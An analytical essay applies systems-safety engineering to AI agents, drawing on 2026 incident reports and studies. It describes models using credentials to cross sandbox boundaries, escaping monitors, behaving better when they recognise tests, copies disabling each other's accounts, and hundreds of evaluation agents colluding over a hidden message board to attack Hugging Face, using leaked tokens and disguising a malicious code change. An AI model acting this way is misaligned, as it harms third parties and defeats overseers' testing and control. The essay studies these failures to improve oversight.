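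Analysts can use STPA-Sec to analyze deliberate attacks, though it missed just over half of those in Walsh and colleagues' wargame. The essay also suggests using AI to strengthen the controllers, for instance with tools that help regulators look further ahead, but nobody knows whether those tools will arrive before they are needed.

### How much depends on the model

If safety were purely a matter of surroundings, then replacing one model with another of similar ability should make little difference. Anthropic has tested this, more or less. It put several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach, and counted how often they used passwords, other credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the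 results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The sandbox was equally weak for all three models, but the worst crossed its boundary more than twelve times as often as the best. A company choosing between these models would be foolish to ignore this difference, even if safety is a property of whole systems.

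The surroundings matter at least as much in the incidents with real victims. All four that Anthropic disclosed took place in tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of mistaken connection. In AISI's exercise, no model could have reached a real maintainer without internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI has since made, all of which would apply to any model: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests.

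A rough calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a well-built sandbox lets through 1 percent of attempts, a weak one lets through all of them, and each model makes attempts at its measured rate.

| | Weak sandbox | Well-built sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 0.39% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.031% |

On these figures, the worse model in the better sandbox is about eight times safer than the better model in the weak sandbox. The company would do best to improve both the model and the sandbox.

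This table's weak point is its assumption that a sandbox stops the same share of attempts whichever model is inside. AISI tested something close to this by asking models to escape simulated sandboxes of differing strength while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, according to 凤凰网, 45 percent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs. When escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor caught nearly every case, so a stronger sandbox made a large difference for the same model.

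Anthropic's test measured how often a model crosses a boundary without being asked to, and AISI's measured how well it can do so when asked. Mythos 5.2 looks much better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test, but it also outperformed every model AISI had previously tested. A sandbox that was good enough for an earlier model may therefore not be good enough for its successor, even if the successor is better behaved. Engineers cannot carry a sandbox's score over from one version to the next, because how well it contains a model depends on the model.

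AISI takes both explanations seriously. It holds that test environments must prevent harm however the models inside them behave, but it also investigated the model's own failures as a contributing cause. Leveson would presumably agree, since she never claimed that the quality of parts doesn't matter.

### Tests that the model recognises

All the figures for how models behave come from tests, which are weaker evidence if the system being tested can detect them. The ordinary software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and made the cars run cleaner during it than on the road. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring the exhaust in normal driving. Engineers had programmed those cars to cheat, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

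AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that overseers depend on are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It may not have concluded that it was, and such a conclusion may not have changed its behaviour, but a tester could treat only the remaining 4 percent of runs as certainly unaffected.

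Take the worst case, in which a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test. Suppose that it goes through 1,000 test runs without doing anything wrong. If all the runs were informative, the testers could be 95 percent confident that its rate of misbehaviour was below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 percent. If only the remaining 4 percent were informative, they would have 40 useful runs, and the limit would be

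$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percent. The same clean record would then support a claim more than 20 times weaker. Running more tests of the same kind would help slowly, and making them harder to distinguish from real work would help a good deal more.

Whether models do behave differently is a separate question, best answered by keeping the model fixed and changing what it knows about the test. peralice (2026) did this on a small scale in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using an artificial task with a tempting shortcut. One version left the task as it stood, and the other added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

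| Share of runs in which the model took the shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line made little difference to the older model, Fable 5.1, but cut cheating by the newer one, Fable 5.2, by about four fifths. It also makes the newer model look like a bigger improvement. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. The study took a couple of days and used one task, picked because it seemed likely to show an effect, and its writer describes it as very tentative.

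A larger study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), got a different result. It compared how six models acted in safety tests and in real use when an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's correct objective changed the score substantially, and telling it a wrong objective moved the score in the opposite direction.

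The two studies may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to revealing the objective. If that explains the difference, the results depend on whether a model has guessed what the testers are looking for. But the studies used different companies' models and different tasks, so this explanation is speculative.

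They do agree that the error can be large, and together they show that it can go in either direction, so testers cannot correct for it by marking every good result down. Anthropic's figures don't show the direction either. Its reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, or even whether they changed for the better.

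Some of Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5 in the sandbox may exist only in tests, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar question from October, when Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5 but disagreed over whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. The sandbox results still show that the model matters, but they are less reliable as a forecast of what Mythos 5.2 will do in an office.

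Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against excusing a model that misbehaves only because it thinks nothing is real, since Mythos 5 had offered the same excuse while attacking real people. An operator who cannot rely on the model to tell a simulation from the real world has to worry about what it does in both.

The remaining remedy is to measure behaviour in use, which worked on Volkswagen. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real work. Rasmussen and Leveson recommend this kind of monitoring for any plant, but when harms are rare and serious, the first informative observation may be the accident. A company can reduce that risk by giving a new model few permissions at first and adding more as its record grows, although a good record with few permissions is only partial evidence about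 how the model would behave with many.

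## Hazards that arise among many AI agents

Careful testing of a single AI agent can miss problems that appear when a company runs several at once. If the agents work on the same code, files or accounts, each controls a process that the others are also changing.

### Gaps and overlaps

Controllers of neighbouring processes may each leave a task to the other, as when the two steelworks departments each waited for the other to repair a signal. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how the US military lost a Milstar satellite because its launch rocket flew with wrong data on a software tape. Several groups had tested the software, but none had used the actual tape, because each thought another group was doing so. The manager they shared was far above them. Leveson cites Faverge's suggestion that the risk grows with the number of management levels between workers and their common manager,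 because communication becomes harder.

When controllers act on the same process, their commands can conflict. On an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, an aid that shows how to steer, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. But the copilot left his on, so the aircraft entered a different mode when the crew selected a lower altitude. This contributed to the aircraft crashing short of the runway.

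Anthropic set up a similar conflict between AI agents after seeing something like it in real use. In the experiment, described in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different target language. At first, none knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents noticed changes they had not made, took them for deliberate obstruction, and escalated to disabling each other's accounts.

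Each instruction was reasonable by itself, and the trouble came from combining them, as with the two plant processes that were stable only when apart. The agents' process models left out the other agents. The agents were copies of one model, but this did not prevent the conflict, because their instructions differed and nobody above them was responsible for choosing the language. An analyst who drew the control structure would have seen three controllers acting on one program with no common controller to settle conflicts.

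### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once to test how well its models could attack software. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact their report.

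OpenAI had assumed that agents without internet access could not reach anyone. But they could all install software from the same internal service, which did not hide one user's activity from another. A stuck agent noticed traces of the others, left a request for help, and got replies from other agents. The service had become an unintended channel between controllers.

Many agents were stuck on tasks that were probably impossible. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

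Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden strings without exploiting the flaws, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the grading worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 appeared to want access to the grading system or information about it. The attack thus resulted largely from a wrong process model that the agents shared.

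People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board in late June |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
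| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the software service, and investigators found that they had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the service, blocked the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert concerned agents acting against OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day |

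The responders in June knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security flaw in one piece of software. The agents found another way to leave messages, and a new board appeared the day after testing resumed. OpenAI had the feedback it needed, but that feedback did not reach the people with the authority to act on it.

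Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI says its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for.

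OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a good enough reason under the new rule.

The agents could have raised the alarm themselves. METR searched all its transcripts and found none that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been

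$$1 - 0.99^{1200} \approx 0.99999$$

Either the chance was much lower than 1 percent, or the agents did not choose independently. Both are likely when nearly all the agents are copies of one model in much the same situation.

### The arrangement and the agents' dispositions

OpenAI's setup made the attack much easier. The company gave agents impossible tasks, a shared service and, in some cases, enough computing budget to run for days. It had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task in the same kind of evaluation. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of what it had been. These experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that the setup made a very large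 difference.

The agents' dispositions mattered too. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was not allowed. One continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. At least one other agent in the same environment recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

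OpenAI traces these dispositions to training. Agents sometimes earned a reward by exploiting their surroundings, and they did so more and more often over one training run. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to improvised channels. The dispositions therefore came partly from one level higher in the control structure, where OpenAI controls the training process and used a feedback score that did not distinguish solving a task from getting around it.

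### Whether tests of one agent could have revealed the hazard

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), concludes from this attack and two other cases that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. A test of a single agent might still have revealed the hazard. On 13 May, during training, an agent could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face using a stranger's access token, a kind of password, that had leaked online. A reviewer who read that one run could have seen that the model was willing to use other people's credentials to finish a task.

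The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, also produced unsanctioned behaviour without hundreds of agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also took part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two. But Anderson says that agents coordinated here too, so the exercise does not show what each would have done alone.

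Testers could even have examined the agents' willingness to cooperate one agent at a time, by planting messages from imaginary colleagues and watching whether the agent joined in. Joining was so common that a few dozen runs would probably have been enough.

It would have been harder to catch an agent starting a board. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 does this. A test of 100 separate agents then has only a 1 percent chance of including one that does, but if a company runs 20,000 agents together, the chance is

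$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

or 86 percent. One founder is enough, because the others only have to find the board. On OpenAI's system, about 50 agents were using the main board within three hours of its first message.

Tests of single agents would also have underestimated what the group could do. METR judged that the agents reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, grading began only after an agent submitted its work and shut down, so no agent could observe its own grading. With the board, an agent near the end of its budget could leave a program running to report on the grading to the others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain such information for the group. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about what agents are willing to do by testing one, but has to test a group to learn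 what the group can do.

### When the checkers share a blind spot

The frost disabled both the tank's sensor and its relief valve, an example of what McDermid and colleagues call a common-cause failure. In a common-mode failure, the parts not only share a cause but fail in the same way, perhaps because they use the same software design. A company that has copies of one AI model check each other's code risks this kind of failure, and a short calculation shows how much protection it can lose.

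Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Now suppose that three tenths of each one's misses come from a blind spot they share. Then 3 percent of errors get past both for that reason, and each checker misses another 7 percent independently. Together they miss about

$$0.03 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percent, which is three and a half times as many as the company would expect if it assumed independence.

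Adding a third copy with the same blind spot lowers this only to about 3.03 percent, and more copies can never bring it below 3 percent. The company would do better to replace the second copy with a worse checker that makes different mistakes. If that checker misses 20 percent of errors, independently of the first, the pair misses only 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. To measure how often two checkers miss the same errors, the company could plant 1,000 errors and count how many get past both. If each checker misses 10 percent, it should expect about 10 if they are independent and 35 if they share the blind spot.

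METR faced this problem in its own investigation. It had far more material than people could read in six days, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on that model. METR found that its analysis agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they read about.

In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the label was deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first analysis might have overstated the problem. One of its reasons was that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

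METR saw no specific sign that its analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out. The case does not prove that the shared model was to blame, since a different model might have been just as charitable. METR believes that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its agents made.

The attackers' belief in a strict grader is another shared error. They based it on a published paper about the evaluation, and it spread through the board. If a hundred of them had voted on whether the grader existed, a large majority would probably have been wrong.

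### Groups that were worse, or better, than their members

Researchers have begun to compare groups of agents directly with single agents. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in 2026, they set up "AI organizations", meaning groups of agents with a common goal. Across 12 tasks, the agents worked either as a consultancy solving business problems or as a software development team. In both settings, groups of safety-trained models met the business goals better than a single safety-trained model, but their solutions were less ethical.

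These two results may be connected. If the most profitable solution is often unethical, then anything that makes agents better at pursuing profit could make their solutions less ethical, including giving a single agent more time. To find out whether working in a group has an effect of its own, researchers would have to compare solutions of equal business value. Either way, a company that replaces one agent with a team would overestimate how ethical the team is if it relied on its tests of the single agent.

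*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that groups of agents can collude, and argues that such failures cannot be reduced to individual agents. This is true in the modest sense of emergence, since collusion requires at least two agents. But a tester could still check one agent's willingness to collude by offering it a corrupt deal.

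People can also create the harmful combination on purpose. In one of Anderson's cases, a hacking group divided an attack among several agents to get past the safeguards.

There is less evidence of groups that were safer than their members. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had apparently also found the Hugging Face credentials the others used, so it applied its principles selectively.

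Another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none. It treated silence as permission, so a slow or absent reviewer could not stop it. If agents have to wait for approval, an absent reviewer delays the step, just as a broken cable on the old railway signals delayed trains.

OpenAI sells a safeguard of this kind with its coding product. When an agent attempts an action that needs special permission, a second model reviews it first and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This is the best evidence so far that adding a model can make a system of agents safer. But the agents in those records did not face a reviewer. They put a great deal of effort into deceiving a grader that did not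 exist, and might have tried to deceive a real reviewer too. A harder test would use the reviewer during a live exercise, in a properly sealed environment, with agents that have been told about it.
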